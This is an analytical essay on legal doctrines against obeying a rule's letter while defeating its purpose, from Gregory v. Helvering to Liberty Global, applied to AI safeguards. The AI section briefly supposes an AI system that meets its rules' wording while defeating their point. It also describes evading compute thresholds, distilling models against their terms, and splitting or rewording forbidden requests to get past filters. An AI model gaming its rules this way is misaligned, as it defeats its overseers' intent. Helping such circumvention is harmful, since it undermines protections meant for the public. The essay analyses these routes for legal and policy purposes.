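# Legal doctrines against evading a rule while obeying its letter, and their use against circumvention of AI safeguards

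## What it means to obey a rule's letter and defeat its purpose

Form-preserving evasion is conduct that satisfies a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Courts and legislatures have dealt with it for centuries, most of all in tax, and have developed doctrines that let judges look past an arrangement's form. The broadest is substance over form, the principle that legal consequences depend on what an arrangement does, not on its label or form. The same problem now arises with rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments attach legal duties to measurable features of AI models, and companies set terms on how customers may use their models. People can comply with the wording of these rules while doing what the rules were meant to prevent.

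### Mrs Gregory's six-day company

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). Evelyn Gregory owned all 5,000 shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which had cost her $350,000. United held 1,000 shares of the Monitor Securities Corporation. It had bought them in 1922 for $10,413.07, according to Polito's critical study of the case, *Helvering v. Gregory* (2014), and by 1928 they were worth $133,333.33. The obvious way for Mrs Gregory to get that money was for United to sell the shares and pay her the proceeds, but United would then have owed tax on its profit, and she would have owed a surtax on the dividend.

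Under section 112(g) of the Revenue Act of 1928, a shareholder who received stock "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization", without giving up any stock in return, was not taxed on the gain at that point. Section 112(i) defined a reorganization to include a company's transfer of all or part of its assets to another company, if the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. The definition did not require the second company to last for any minimum time or to do any business.

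On 18 September 1928 Mrs Gregory had the Averill Corporation set up in Delaware. Two days later (three, according to the Supreme Court) United transferred its Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to her. On 24 September Averill dissolved and transferred its only asset, the Monitor shares, to her. She sold them the same day for $133,333.33.

On her reading, the exemption covered her receipt of the Averill shares, and United owed nothing. She believed she owed tax only on her gain when Averill dissolved, which was $133,333.33 minus $57,325.45 of what she had paid for her United shares, or $76,007.88. Of that gain, 66% qualified for the lower capital gains rates because she had held that proportion of her United shares for more than two years. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue, who heads the federal tax service, treated the full $133,333.33 as a dividend from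 United and demanded another $10,678.16.

She initially won before the Board of Tax Appeals. In *Gregory v. Commissioner* (Steenhagen, 1932), the Board held that Averill was a lawful corporation that had done what its owner created it to do, however briefly. It reasoned that Congress had not left the Commissioner free to recognise the corporate form in some cases and ignore it in others. It considered a statute drafted in such detail "a literal expression of the taxing policy", which left judges only small gaps to fill.

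The appeal court reversed that ruling in March 1934. In *Helvering v. Gregory*, Judge Learned Hand (1934) accepted that anyone may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, and that a transaction fitting an exemption does not lose it because the taxpayer wanted to save tax. He also rejected the Commissioner's view that Averill was a nullity, because the company had existed, the shares had changed hands, and "all these steps were real". But he wrote that a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". The committee reports showed that Congress had wanted to keep tax from blocking ordinary business transactions, such as a merger or a division, in which the owners' money stays in the venture. A company that lasted a few days, to carry shares to an owner who was about to sell them, did not serve that purpose.

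The U.S. Supreme Court agreed unanimously on 7 January 1935. Justice George Sutherland asked whether what she did, "apart from the tax motive, was the thing which the statute intended". He read the definition of a reorganization together with the words "plan of reorganization" in the neighbouring clause, and took those words to mean a plan to reorganize a corporate business. Averill had no business, so the transaction did not count as a reorganization even though it met every term of the definition.

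Nobody had lied, and the two sides agreed on the facts down to the cent. Officially, Mrs Gregory lost because the arrangement, apart from the tax saving, contained nothing that the exemption was there to protect, not because she wanted to save tax. That distinction is harder to draw than Sutherland made it sound, since his opinion also dwells on the "sole object" of the plan, and an object is not easy to tell from a motive.

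Later courts relied heavily on the case. Layser (2023), in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, quotes the legal scholar David Elkins, who calls it the "intellectual godfather" of every doctrine that restricts tax planning. But Elkins (2024), in *Gregory v. Helvering*, questions the general assumption that Gregory abused the reorganization rules at all. Likhovski (2004), in *The Duke and the Lady*, points to the political context of Hand's ruling. In the weeks before it, the public was following revelations about the tax schemes of leading bankers and industrialists, including Andrew Mellon, a former Secretary of the Treasury.

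Polito makes the most developed argument against the decision. Hand assumed that Congress wanted corporate profit taxed twice, first in the company and then in the shareholder's hands, and he invented a "business purpose" requirement to protect that norm. In Polito's view, Congress had adopted no such norm. The statute was a compromise between rival ideas of sound taxation, its wording was the best evidence of that compromise, and a judge who completed the "melody" was undoing it. This is a serious objection, and the telecommunications group Liberty Global went to court with the US government over a version of it in the 2020s. It seems less convincing on the facts of Mrs Gregory's case. The literal reading would have made the surtax on dividends close to optional for anyone who owned a company outright, had a saleable asset inside it and could wait a week. It is hard to believe that Congress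 agreed to that. Congress has since added conditions to the exemption that her transaction would not have met, and Polito does not ask the courts to overturn the decision now.

### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which reduces the tax owed by means the text allows, from evasion, which breaks the law, usually by concealment. According to a standard treatise cited in Nielsen's *Textualism Without Tax Shelters*, evasion involves deception or the destruction of records, while someone engaged in avoidance is prepared to tell the tax authority everything. Nielsen also repeats an example from the scholar Joseph Isenbergh, in which Congress helps farmers by allowing a tax deduction for cows. A man who owns no cows and claims the deduction for his dogs is evading tax, but a rich investor who buys a large herd for the deductions is avoiding it.

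A scheme can be called avoidance whether or not it works in law. Tax Policy Associates, a British think tank, points out that "tax avoidance" has no single legal definition, and that a lawyer advising on a scheme works through many specific rules instead. Evasion is a crime that can lead to prison, while failed avoidance normally leads to a bill, as it did for Mrs Gregory. People still blur the two. The British text *Tax Avoidance* relays a complaint that ministers had called certain pay schemes illegal when the tax authority claimed only that they did not reduce anyone's tax. Hand wrote of a desire "to avoid, or, if one choose, to evade" taxation, as if the choice of verb hardly mattered. Despite its name, form-preserving evasion is mostly avoidance of the kind that works against a rule's purpose.

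Some writers call this middle ground "avoision". An early use of the word is in *Tax avoision* (Ilersic, 1979), a collection of articles. The economists who contributed to it saw no economic difference between avoidance and evasion, and saw the moral difference blurring too. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), a catalogue of possible routes around the European Union's AI Act, defines avoision as conduct that complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to its intent in some way, and makes economic sense compared with ordinary compliance. One of its examples is Japan's use of a "scientific research" exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year.

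Another of their examples is harder to judge. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that did not count as "genetically modified". Yew and colleagues rightly say only that this was "perhaps" against the regulation's intent. The producers got around the rule if its purpose was to regulate crops with those qualities, but they complied fully if its purpose was to limit one laboratory technique, because they stopped using it.

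The Roman jurist Paulus, in a passage that survives in Justinian's *Digest*, wrote that a person who does what a law forbids acts against the law, while one who keeps to its words but gets around its sense acts in fraud of it. Legal systems descended from Roman law still have a doctrine of fraud on the law (*fraus legis*, or in French *fraude à la loi*), which can apply even when no one has lied. Under the Spanish Civil Code's version, which is typical, when someone uses the text of one provision to reach a result that the legal system forbids, the court applies the provision they were trying to avoid.

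### Why a precise rule leaves room

A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, both for a person deciding what to do and for the judge assessing it later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

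A rule this clear will fit its purpose poorly in some cases, because it usually relies on something an official can check to stand in for what the lawmaker cares about. In the 1928 Act, control of the new company immediately after the transfer stood in for an owner's continuing stake in a business. Some acts the lawmaker wants to reach fall outside a rule's wording and escape, while some innocent acts fall within it and are caught. Wider wording lets fewer of the first kind escape but usually catches more of the second. With an exemption the problem is reversed, as in Mrs Gregory's case, where the wording exempted more than Congress intended. Only wording that matched the lawmaker's purpose exactly would avoid both errors, and nobody can draft that for transactions that haven't been invented yet.

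A gap that hardly mattered when a law passed can soon be widely exploited once people have a reason to look for it. Nielsen describes an early case. The Revenue Act of 1916 let taxpayers deduct all the interest they paid, while the interest they received on state and local bonds was tax-free. Suppose an investor with a 40% tax rate borrows $1,000 at 10% and buys bonds that yield 8%. The investor pays $100 in interest and receives $80, losing $20 before tax. But the deduction saves $40 in tax, so the investor ends up $20 ahead. A year after the Act passed, Congress ended the deduction for interest on debt taken on to buy tax-exempt securities. This is a specific anti-avoidance rule, a clause that closes one known route. Taxpayers went on to borrow against other lightly taxed assets, and the courts were usually the first to deal with each new version.

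A standard leaves less room for this kind of evasion, because there is no exact line to stop just short of. It also leaves honest people less sure of what is allowed. Most tax systems now combine detailed rules with a standard like the one in *Gregory*. Each time a judge uses the standard to correct a rule, people can rely on that rule a little less. Nielsen finds that this worry about reliance drives most of the resistance to such doctrines among textualists, the judges who give priority to a statute's words.

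### The same conduct around AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is a legal duty, contract term or technical measure meant to prevent dangerous development or use of an AI model. Many safeguards are rules in Kaplow's sense. The clearest example is the compute threshold. Training a model takes an enormous number of small calculations that gradually adjust it, and a legislature can impose duties on models whose training took more than a set number of them, such as 10^25 or 10^26. The count is a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, the model is likely to be. Yew and colleagues cite earlier work that describes this proxy as open to gaming. They also explain why a company might prefer gaming it to breaking the law outright. By the estimates they collect, compliance with the EU's Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives a company reason to escape the duties, but fines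 of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue give it reason to do so while staying within the Act's wording.

Two other terms describe common techniques. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Task decomposition means dividing a task into smaller requests that each look acceptable alone, and people routinely divide large jobs for ordinary reasons. Either technique can be used to get around a safeguard, but banning the technique itself would also catch many people who use it legitimately.

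Four situations raise the problem:

- A developer arranges its training so that the model stays below a statutory threshold, although the model is of the kind the legislature wanted to cover.
- A rival company uses distillation to get much of the value of a model whose owner has forbidden that use.
- A user who cannot get help with a forbidden task divides it into requests that the model will answer.
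- An AI system that has to reach a goal within a set of rules finds, without anyone asking for it, a way to meet their wording and defeat their point.

None of these is open rule-breaking. By contrast, a developer that passes the threshold and reports a false figure has broken the law, and so has a rival that steals a model's files. Such cases can be hard to prove, but they need no special doctrine. A single case may well involve both kinds of conduct. For example, a company that distils a model through accounts opened under false names is also committing ordinary deception.

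Evasion also differs from a rule becoming outdated. Suppose training methods improve until a model built with a tenth of the computation is as dangerous as those the legislature had in mind. A developer that adopts the new methods because they are cheaper is not evading the rule, even though its model falls below the computation threshold and escapes every duty. The remedy is to amend the threshold. If a court instead stretched it to cover that developer, it would penalise someone who had not tried to avoid the rule and had no warning that it applied.

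In the harder cases, which fall in between, a developer may change its plans both because another method is cheaper and because it keeps the developer under the threshold. Whether that defeats the law's purpose depends on whether the legislature chose the threshold to catch every model above a certain level of danger or to leave everyone under the threshold alone.

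## Finding the rule's purpose and the authority to look past its text

A judge needs authority to put a rule's purpose ahead of its words. In *Gregory*, the U.S. Supreme Court hardly discussed the source of that authority. Ninety years later, American judges still disagree about it, and in 2026 a federal appeals court split over it in a case where the two sides agreed on nearly everything else.

### Project Soy

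That case was the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Liberty Global, Inc. (LGI) was the American part of a telecommunications group with a British parent, Liberty Global plc. LGI held, through a British subsidiary, 56.6% of Telenet Group Holding, a listed Belgian company that owned the operating business Telenet Group. Selling that stake to the parent would produce a taxable gain of $2.4 billion.

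The 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act had just changed how the United States taxes foreign profits. American owners had generally paid no U.S. tax on a foreign company's earnings until the money came home. The Act taxes them every year on most of the earnings of foreign companies they control, which it calls global intangible low-taxed income (GILTI). In return, section 245A lets an American company deduct dividends from a foreign subsidiary. The district court found that Congress meant these provisions to work together, with the deduction available only for earnings exempt from GILTI.

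They did not quite fit. Only an American shareholder who held the foreign company on the last day of its tax year owed the yearly tax. If the shareholder sold a few days earlier, that year's earnings could escape GILTI and still count towards the deduction. They counted because the tax code treats the gain on such a sale as a dividend, up to the amount of the foreign company's earnings. The more earnings Telenet Group Holding had on its books before the sale, the more of the $2.4 billion LGI could deduct. LGI and its advisers called the gap a "last day of year rule/mismatch". Their plan for using it, codenamed Project Soy, went through sixteen versions and had four steps:

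1. Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion under a Belgian company-law procedure. This gave its owner, Telenet Group Holding, a money claim against it.
2. Telenet Group Holding bought a finance company from Telenet Group for $4. American tax law did not recognise the finance company as a separate entity, so the loans it had made to Telenet Group now counted as loans from Telenet Group Holding itself.
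3. Telenet Group replaced some of its common stock with debt and debt-like preferred stock, and changed its Belgian legal form. Until then American tax law had treated it as a division of Telenet Group Holding, and the new form made it a separate corporation. For tax purposes Telenet Group Holding had now exchanged the whole business for stock, preferred stock and debt, and had made a gain of $4.6 billion.
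4. On 28 December 2018 LGI's British subsidiary sold the Telenet stake to the group's parent for a $3.2 billion note.

The district court put the earnings manufactured in the first three steps at $4.8 billion, twice the gain they had to cover. All of these earnings came from dealings between related companies.

The Treasury tried to close the gap in 2019 with a regulation retroactive to the start of 2018. LGI's executives had heard before they finalised the plan that this might happen. In its first tax return, LGI followed the regulation, reporting almost $2 billion of the new earnings as GILTI, paying the tax and deducting about $360 million. Two months later it filed an amended return that treated the regulation as invalid and deducted the full $2.4 billion, and it then sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. The court first ruled for LGI because the Treasury had issued the regulation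 without public notice and comment. The government then relied on the economic substance doctrine, which denies tax benefits to transactions with no real effect or purpose apart from tax. Congress had written that doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010.

LGI admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and served no substantial purpose besides tax, so they failed both parts of the section's test. It also admitted that it probably would not have taken them without the sale in view. On appeal, the government did not dispute that Project Soy complied mechanically with the tax code. LGI did not argue that Congress had wanted the deduction to work this way, only that the doctrine did not apply.

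### When the doctrine is "relevant"

Section 7701(o) applies its test to "any transaction to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", but it doesn't define relevance. Courts must decide whether the doctrine is relevant "in the same manner as if this subsection had never been ...". They therefore have to rely on the older cases, in which no judge had used the word "relevance".

The Tenth Circuit ruled for the government, two to one, on 21 April 2026. Judge Michael Murphy, writing for the majority, held that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically "to obtain a benefit not intended by Congress". He reasoned that courts had for decades disregarded transactions that met the code's literal terms but had no substance. Because section 7701(o) defines the doctrine as the one those courts applied, he concluded that Congress had adopted a doctrine that can defeat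 literal compliance. He also found support in the history, since Congress had acted partly because of concern about a 2004 trial court ruling that using the doctrine to trump "mere compliance with the Code" would violate the separation of powers.

LGI also argued that the doctrine does not apply to ordinary business choices, such as forming a company or raising money through debt, and that Project Soy consisted of such choices. Murphy rejected this argument and judged the plan as a whole. He pointed out that tax advisers could otherwise protect any scheme by adding a few ordinary steps.

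Judge Allison Eid dissented. If the doctrine applies whenever a transaction fails the two-part test, she wrote, Congress had no reason to add that it applies only where relevant. This is a good objection to the district court, which had said "at the risk of tautology" that the doctrine applies when a transaction lacks economic substance. It has less force against Murphy, who separately asked whether Congress intended the benefit. Eid thought that question had no clear limits and gave the government "a blank check" to apply the doctrine to whatever transactions it disliked.

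Her own test starts from the wording of the provision that grants the benefit. Some statutory terms, such as "loss", "indebtedness" or the "owner" of a building, describe an economic fact, so a court may look past the taxpayer's label and check whether a supposed loss is really a loss. Eid read *Gregory* this way, as a case about whether a so-called reorganization really was one. Other provisions offer a choice, such as how a business is classified for tax purposes, and there a court has no underlying fact to check. She relied on *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which the U.S. Supreme Court let a lender deduct losses from a transaction it had entered into to generate them, because nobody doubted that the losses had occurred.

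On that test the doctrine does not reach Project Soy. The gain on the sale was real and the seller was free to choose the date. As for the earnings from the third step, the government accepted that it would have taxed them if the sale had waited for the last day of the tax year. Eid asked how earnings could be artificial on 28 December and real on 31 December. (She would still have sent the case back, so that the district court could consider the step-transaction doctrine.)

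This is her best point, but a company that meant to keep the stake until 31 December would have had no reason to create the earnings, which would only have brought it a tax bill. LGI came close to saying so when it admitted that the first three steps were unlikely without the sale. The earnings were real enough to tax, but it doesn't follow that Congress meant to allow a deduction for them.

LGI asked for a rehearing on 5 June, and industry groups representing large taxpayers filed briefs in support, according to Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026). The Tenth Circuit refused on 17 August, though Eid and two of the other eleven judges voted to rehear the case. LGI then had until mid-November to petition the U.S. Supreme Court, or longer with an extension. News outlets had reported no petition by early December.

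Tax advisers disliked the ruling's vagueness as much as its result. In *Divided 10th Circuit affirms District Court on economic substance doctrine* (2026), a note to clients, the law firm Davis Polk complained that the ruling gives no meaningful guidance on when the doctrine applies. In Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026), the litigation director of a taxpayers' group that had sided with LGI predicted that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would use the doctrine more aggressively.

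### The surgeon's insurance companies

Eid's dissent from the refusal to rehear cited *Patel v. Commissioner*, a Tax Court decision from five months before the panel's ruling. In *Patel*, Jones (2025) wrote for eighteen judges that section 7701(o) does require a separate finding of relevance, and expressly disagreed with the district court in LGI's case.

Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas, had set up two small insurance companies to insure his medical businesses. The businesses deducted the premiums, and a small insurer can choose to pay tax only on its investment income. The premiums came to just over $4.5 million over the years at issue. The businesses also kept their commercial insurance, often against the same risks, for between $68,000 and $106,000 a year. Patel's assistant once wrote to ask for "the max" that could go into the company.

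To decide whether the doctrine was relevant, Jones looked for earlier cases of the same kind. The closest was a 1995 appeal about a company that had insured itself through a thinly funded subsidiary in Bermuda, where the court had asked whether the subsidiary was a sham. The doctrine was relevant because courts had already applied it to this sort of arrangement, and Patel and his wife lost. They had also argued that Congress invited the arrangement when it gave small insurers a tax break. Jones replied that Congress had not invited anyone to deduct premiums paid for something that was not insurance.

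*Patel* helps Eid less than she suggests. It supports her view that relevance is a separate question, but the court answered that question by comparison with past cases and did not ask whether the statute contains an economic term. The decision also leaves courts as free as they were before 2010 to apply the doctrine in new settings. Comparison gives taxpayers more warning than Murphy's test, at least where there are cases to compare. When a scheme is the first of its kind, a judge has to decide which older one it resembles, which is hard without some view of what the rule was for.

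### When Congress authorised the empty form

LGI relied most on a case that the taxpayers had won. In *Summa Holdings v. Comm'r of Internal Revenue*, Sutton (2017) ruled for the Benenson family, who had combined two tax breaks. One was the domestic international sales corporation (DISC), a shell company that Congress created to encourage exports. An exporter can pay a DISC "commissions" and deduct them, although the DISC does nothing to earn them. The other was the Roth IRA, a retirement account that people fund from taxed income and whose growth they later withdraw tax-free. In 2008 nobody could contribute more than $5,000 to one, and single people with incomes above $116,000 could contribute nothing.

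In 2001 the Benenson family's two sons each opened a Roth IRA with $3,500, and each account paid $1,500 for shares in a new DISC. Between 2002 and 2008 the family moved $5,182,314 from its company, Summa Holdings, into the accounts through the DISC. A holding company in between paid 33% tax on the dividends. By 2008 each account held more than $3 million, and both sons earned too much that year to contribute anything directly. The Commissioner of Internal Revenue agreed that the family had complied with every relevant provision, but he treated the payments as dividends to the company's main shareholders, followed by forbidden contributions to the accounts. The Tax Court upheld his decision, but the Sixth Circuit reversed.

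Sutton accepted that a court may look through a taxpayer's label to see what a transaction was, but he said it may not change what the statute means because the result looks like avoidance. "'Form' is 'substance' when it comes to law", he wrote. Congress designed DISCs to have no substance, so their lack of it was no reason to disregard them. It made no difference whether Congress had let Roth IRAs own DISCs by oversight.

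The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in *Mazzei v. Commissioner* (2021). The Mazzei family's Roth IRAs had paid a few hundred dollars for shares in a foreign sales corporation, another type of shell that Congress had created for exporters, and collected more than half a million dollars in dividends. The Tax Court had held that the family really owned the shares because the accounts had put almost nothing at risk. The appeal court reversed. It held that Congress had knowingly chosen to disregard substance for these shells, and the Commissioner could not invoke it to undo that choice.

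In *Liberty Global*, Murphy distinguished *Summa Holdings* because Congress had authorised the empty transactions there, while nothing in the 2017 Act authorised LGI's. Eid answered with Sutton's remark about oversight. The two results can be reconciled, because Congress made the DISC empty and LGI made its own steps empty. The reasoning is harder to reconcile. In *Summa Holdings*, the Benensons put millions of dollars into accounts with a $5,000 limit, which almost completely defeated the limit's purpose, and the court still upheld the arrangement. When several permitted steps add up to a benefit Congress never foresaw, Sutton would let the taxpayer keep it and Murphy would not.

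### Should courts repair drafting errors?

Sutton's opinion and Eid's dissent both rest on the textualist view that a court should apply the statute Congress passed, mistakes included. Sutton begins with Caligula, who posted his tax laws too high for anyone to read, and asks what use there is in publishing a law if the government can undo transactions that its words allow. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Sixth Circuit Panel Finds IRS Cannot Use Substance Over Form* quotes his further argument that courts should not close the gaps in a complicated code, because that would reward Congress for writing one. Eid quotes a Supreme Court warning against judges who "rescue Congress from its drafting errors". She also points out that the tax code is meant to encourage some kinds of investment and keep tax easy to calculate, as well as to raise revenue, so a judge who appeals to "what Congress intended"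 may simply be choosing one aim over another.

The argument about fair warning is weak on LGI's facts. The company knew it was using a mismatch that the Treasury might close retroactively. Courts had been applying the doctrine for most of a century, and section 7701(o) was already in the tax code in 2018. That section is also awkward for textualists in general, because under its text literal compliance may not be enough, though how often that is the case remains open.

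The argument that repairs belong to Congress is stronger. The Treasury tried to close this gap with a regulation, but the regulation was invalid because the Treasury had skipped a required procedure. The government then used the doctrine to get the same result. Congress ended the last-day rule in its tax act of July 2025, though only for later years. If the Tenth Circuit had left the repair to Congress, LGI would have received its refund and the law would still have improved. Many people would find that hard to accept when $2.4 billion is at stake, but the position is coherent, and courts must accept such results if everyone else is to rely on what the code says.

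Another line from *Summa Holdings*, reproduced in Tax Controversy 360's *Sixth Circuit Sets Limits on the Application of the Substance-Over-Form Doctrine* (2017), offers some common ground: a purpose "must be grounded in text" and "cannot be invoked to save the statute from itself". Some purposes can meet that standard. In LGI's case the district court relied on how the 2017 Act links the deduction to the yearly tax on foreign earnings, not on a general wish to tax companies more. A judge who can point to such a link has a much stronger basis than one who starts from a law's preamble, or from the belief that the legislature would surely have disapproved.

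Outside tax law, American courts have less authority to look past a statute's text. Sutton wrote that if the Benensons' case had concerned any other part of the federal code, the family's compliance with the text would have ended it. Under an AI statute with no equivalent of section 7701(o), courts would likewise start from the position that complying with the text is enough.

### The British answer

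British judges came to treat the matter as one of interpretation, in a line of cases that began with *W. T. Ramsay v. Inland Revenue Commissioners* (1981). A company had made a taxable gain on a farm and bought a ready-made scheme that produced a matching loss on paper, along with a second gain that was supposed to be exempt from tax. When the scheme ended, the company was back where it had started, apart from the fees. The House of Lords, then the highest court, looked at the scheme as a whole and found no real loss to deduct.

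In *Barclays Mercantile v. Mawson* (2004) the House of Lords rejected the view, which lawyers had held for some years, that *Ramsay* created a special rule against tax avoidance. It adopted the Hong Kong judge Robert Ribeiro's test of whether the provisions, "construed purposively, were intended to apply to the transaction, viewed realistically". A purposive reading can leave a tax benefit in place, and the taxpayer in *Barclays Mercantile* won. It had claimed an allowance for buying a gas pipeline that it leased back to the seller, and the statute required only that the buyer had really spent the money for its trade, which it had.

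The UK Supreme Court's decision in *Hurstwood Properties v. Rossendale Borough Council* (2021) is especially useful for other fields because it concerned who owed a duty. Owners of empty commercial buildings in England must pay a local tax, and the Act defines the owner as the person "entitled to possession". Some landlords granted short leases to shell companies that had no assets or business and would soon be dissolved or liquidated. The leases were genuine, so on a literal reading the shells were entitled to possession and owed the tax instead of the landlords.

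The court reasoned that one of the Act's main aims in taxing empty property is to push owners to bring buildings back into use, which works only if the person taxed has the power to do so. It therefore read "entitled to possession" to mean having a real and practical ability to occupy the building or let it out. The shells had no such ability, so the councils' claims against the landlords could go ahead.

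Like Eid's approach, this one ties the inquiry to a particular word. But the British judges went further than she would, because they read "entitled to possession" in light of the Act's purpose even though it is a legal term rather than an economic one. They still needed a word that could have the meaning they gave it, and purposive interpretation cannot supply such a word where the statute contains none.

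### The duty has to exist already

Courts can use these doctrines to read an existing duty broadly, but not to create one for somebody the rule never bound. In each of these cases, the law already bound the person who lost. Mrs Gregory and LGI were subject to income tax, so they still had to pay it when the court refused the relief they claimed. The landlords in *Hurstwood* were among the people whom the Act might charge, and the court decided that they counted as owners under it. The court could not have used the same reasoning to collect the tax from the advisers who designed the leases, because the Act puts no duty on advisers.

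This condition matters more for AI safeguards than for tax. Nearly everyone with an income is subject to income tax, and people avoid it by claiming exceptions. A judge can strike out an exception and let the general duty apply. But a law with a compute threshold usually imposes no duty on a developer below the threshold, so a judge who wants to apply it has to find that the developer falls within the law's own definitions, as the landlords fell within the definition of an owner.

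AI safeguards also differ in whom they bind:

| Safeguard | Whom it binds | Who may be outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The people and companies it defines, within its territorial reach | A developer that does not meet the definition on any fair reading |
| Contract term | Those who agreed to it | Someone who obtains a model's outputs from a third party and never accepted the terms |
| Export rule | Exporters and, under US rules, people abroad who pass on a covered item | Someone who builds an equivalent without any covered item |
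| Technical filter | Nobody, although it may block their requests | Everyone, unless a statute or contract forbids getting around it |

A filter can refuse a request, but it imposes no legal duty. If someone rewords a forbidden request until the filter lets it through, a court has to look for a statute or contract term that bound the person. It can then consider the purpose of that statute or term.

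## Deciding when separate steps count as one

Liberty Global lost partly because the Tenth Circuit judged Project Soy as a whole. To judge a plan this way, a court must decide which steps belong to it. A sale that follows a merger, for example, may have been the reason for the merger or be unrelated to it. American courts use the step-transaction doctrine to treat formally separate steps as one transaction when they belong to one plan. In a passage reprinted in The Tax Adviser, an accountants' magazine, the Tax Court compared the typical case to a journey from A to D with unnecessary stops at B and C, made only because the direct route would be taxed differently. A court may ignore or rearrange those stops.

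### A sale that changed sellers overnight

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.* (1945), Minnie Miller and her husband owned all the shares of a company that owned one apartment building. Between October 1939 and February 1940, the company negotiated to sell the building to its tenants and two of their relatives. The parties agreed on terms orally, and the tenants paid $1,000. When everyone met on 22 February to put the agreement in writing, the company's lawyer told the buyers that the sale could not go ahead because the company would owe a large income tax on it.

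Under Treasury regulations, a company that closed down and handed its property to its shareholders made no taxable gain. So the next day the company transferred the building to the Millers as a "liquidating dividend". The Millers then signed a contract to sell it to the tenants' sister on substantially the same terms, with the $1,000 counted towards the price. She received title three days later.

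The Tax Court found that the company had never really abandoned its negotiations, and the Supreme Court accepted that finding. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the transaction "must be viewed as a whole", from the start of negotiations to the completed sale. A seller could not escape tax by using someone else "as a conduit through which to pass title". The company objected that it had signed nothing and that Florida law did not enforce oral agreements to sell land, but Black thought this unimportant because the company had in substance made the sale.

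Five years later the Court let a very similar sale stand. In *United States v. Cumberland Public Service Co.* (1950), the shareholders of a small power company offered their shares to a cooperative. The cooperative wanted the company's equipment instead, but the company refused to sell it because of the tax. The shareholders then offered to take the equipment out of the company and sell it themselves, and the cooperative agreed. The trial court found that the sale was the shareholders' own, and the Supreme Court again accepted the trial court's finding. Black, who wrote both opinions, conceded that the distinction between a sale by the company and a sale by its shareholders could be "shadowy and artificial" when the company had few owners. The tax motive was as plain as in the Millers' case, but this time the shareholders had made the bargain themselves, so the practical lesson for tax planners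 was to keep the company out of the talks.

### What the three tests ask

Courts have developed three tests for treating separate steps as one. Judge Charles Simpson set them out in the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987), where he said there is no universally accepted rule for choosing among them.

The binding commitment test asks whether, at the time of the first step, someone was legally obligated, for example by contract, to take the later one. Even a firm intention is not enough. The result is easy to predict but also easy to manipulate, because the parties can avoid meeting the test by leaving the last step unsigned. Simpson quoted a 1969 ruling that the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it reached only steps the parties were bound to take. Courts seldom use this test now.

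Under the end result test, a court treats separate steps as one transaction if the parties intended them from the outset as parts of a single transaction leading to a particular result. Evidence of that intent can include the history of the negotiations, planning memos, what people told their lawyers and bankers, and how soon one step followed another. This is the broadest of the three tests. It also makes planning less certain, because a judge has to decide afterwards what the parties intended at the outset.

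Under the mutual interdependence test, the court asks whether the legal relations created by one step would have been "fruitless without a completion of the series". It considers what each step was worth by itself and whether anyone would have taken it alone. In the U.S. Tax Court case *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner*, landowners had sold parcels of land to a conservation group at a discount and deducted the discount as a gift. The tax authority argued that the transfers of three parcels were interdependent. The court treated them as separate because the group held a separate option on each parcel and could use any one without the others, depending on how much money Congress provided.

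The end result and interdependence tests overlap. Simpson pointed out that a judge often has to find out what the parties hoped to achieve before deciding whether a step would have been pointless on its own, and he called interdependence a variation of the end result test.

### Two deals with McDonald's

Two acquisitions by McDonald's show how much the choice of test can matter, and when it doesn't. In both, McDonald's bought franchise owners' businesses with its own shares, and the owners sold nearly all of those shares within nine months. The tax exemption for reorganizations, which Mrs Gregory had claimed, also covered mergers, but at the time it required the acquired business's shareholders to keep a substantial stake in the combined business. If a court treated the merger and the later sale as one transaction, the owners had in effect sold their businesses for cash.

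The first deal was with a group led by Melvin Garb and Harold Stern. The group wanted cash, but McDonald's wanted to pay in shares so that it could use a favourable accounting method. As a compromise, the group agreed to take 361,235 shares on 1 April 1973, and McDonald's agreed to include them in a public offering planned for June so that the group could sell quickly. McDonald's postponed the offering when the share price fell from $60 to $52. The group sold almost all of its shares on 3 October, at more than $71 each.

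Unusually, the taxpayer wanted the steps treated as one. If McDonald's had bought the restaurants in a taxable purchase, its subsidiaries could base their depreciation deductions on the price of about $29 million instead of the previous owners' lower figures. The dispute was over $566,403 in tax.

In *McDonald's of Zion v. Commissioner* (1981), the Tax Court found that the group had always meant to sell, but it treated the merger and the sale as separate because nobody in the group had promised to sell and McDonald's did not care whether they did. The Seventh Circuit reversed on the same facts in *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982). The appeal judges thought the Tax Court had claimed to apply the interdependence test but had in fact required a binding commitment. They asked instead whether the merger would have happened without the guarantee that the group could sell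 its shares, and answered "certainly no". They also had little doubt that every step served to cash the group out, which satisfies the end result test.

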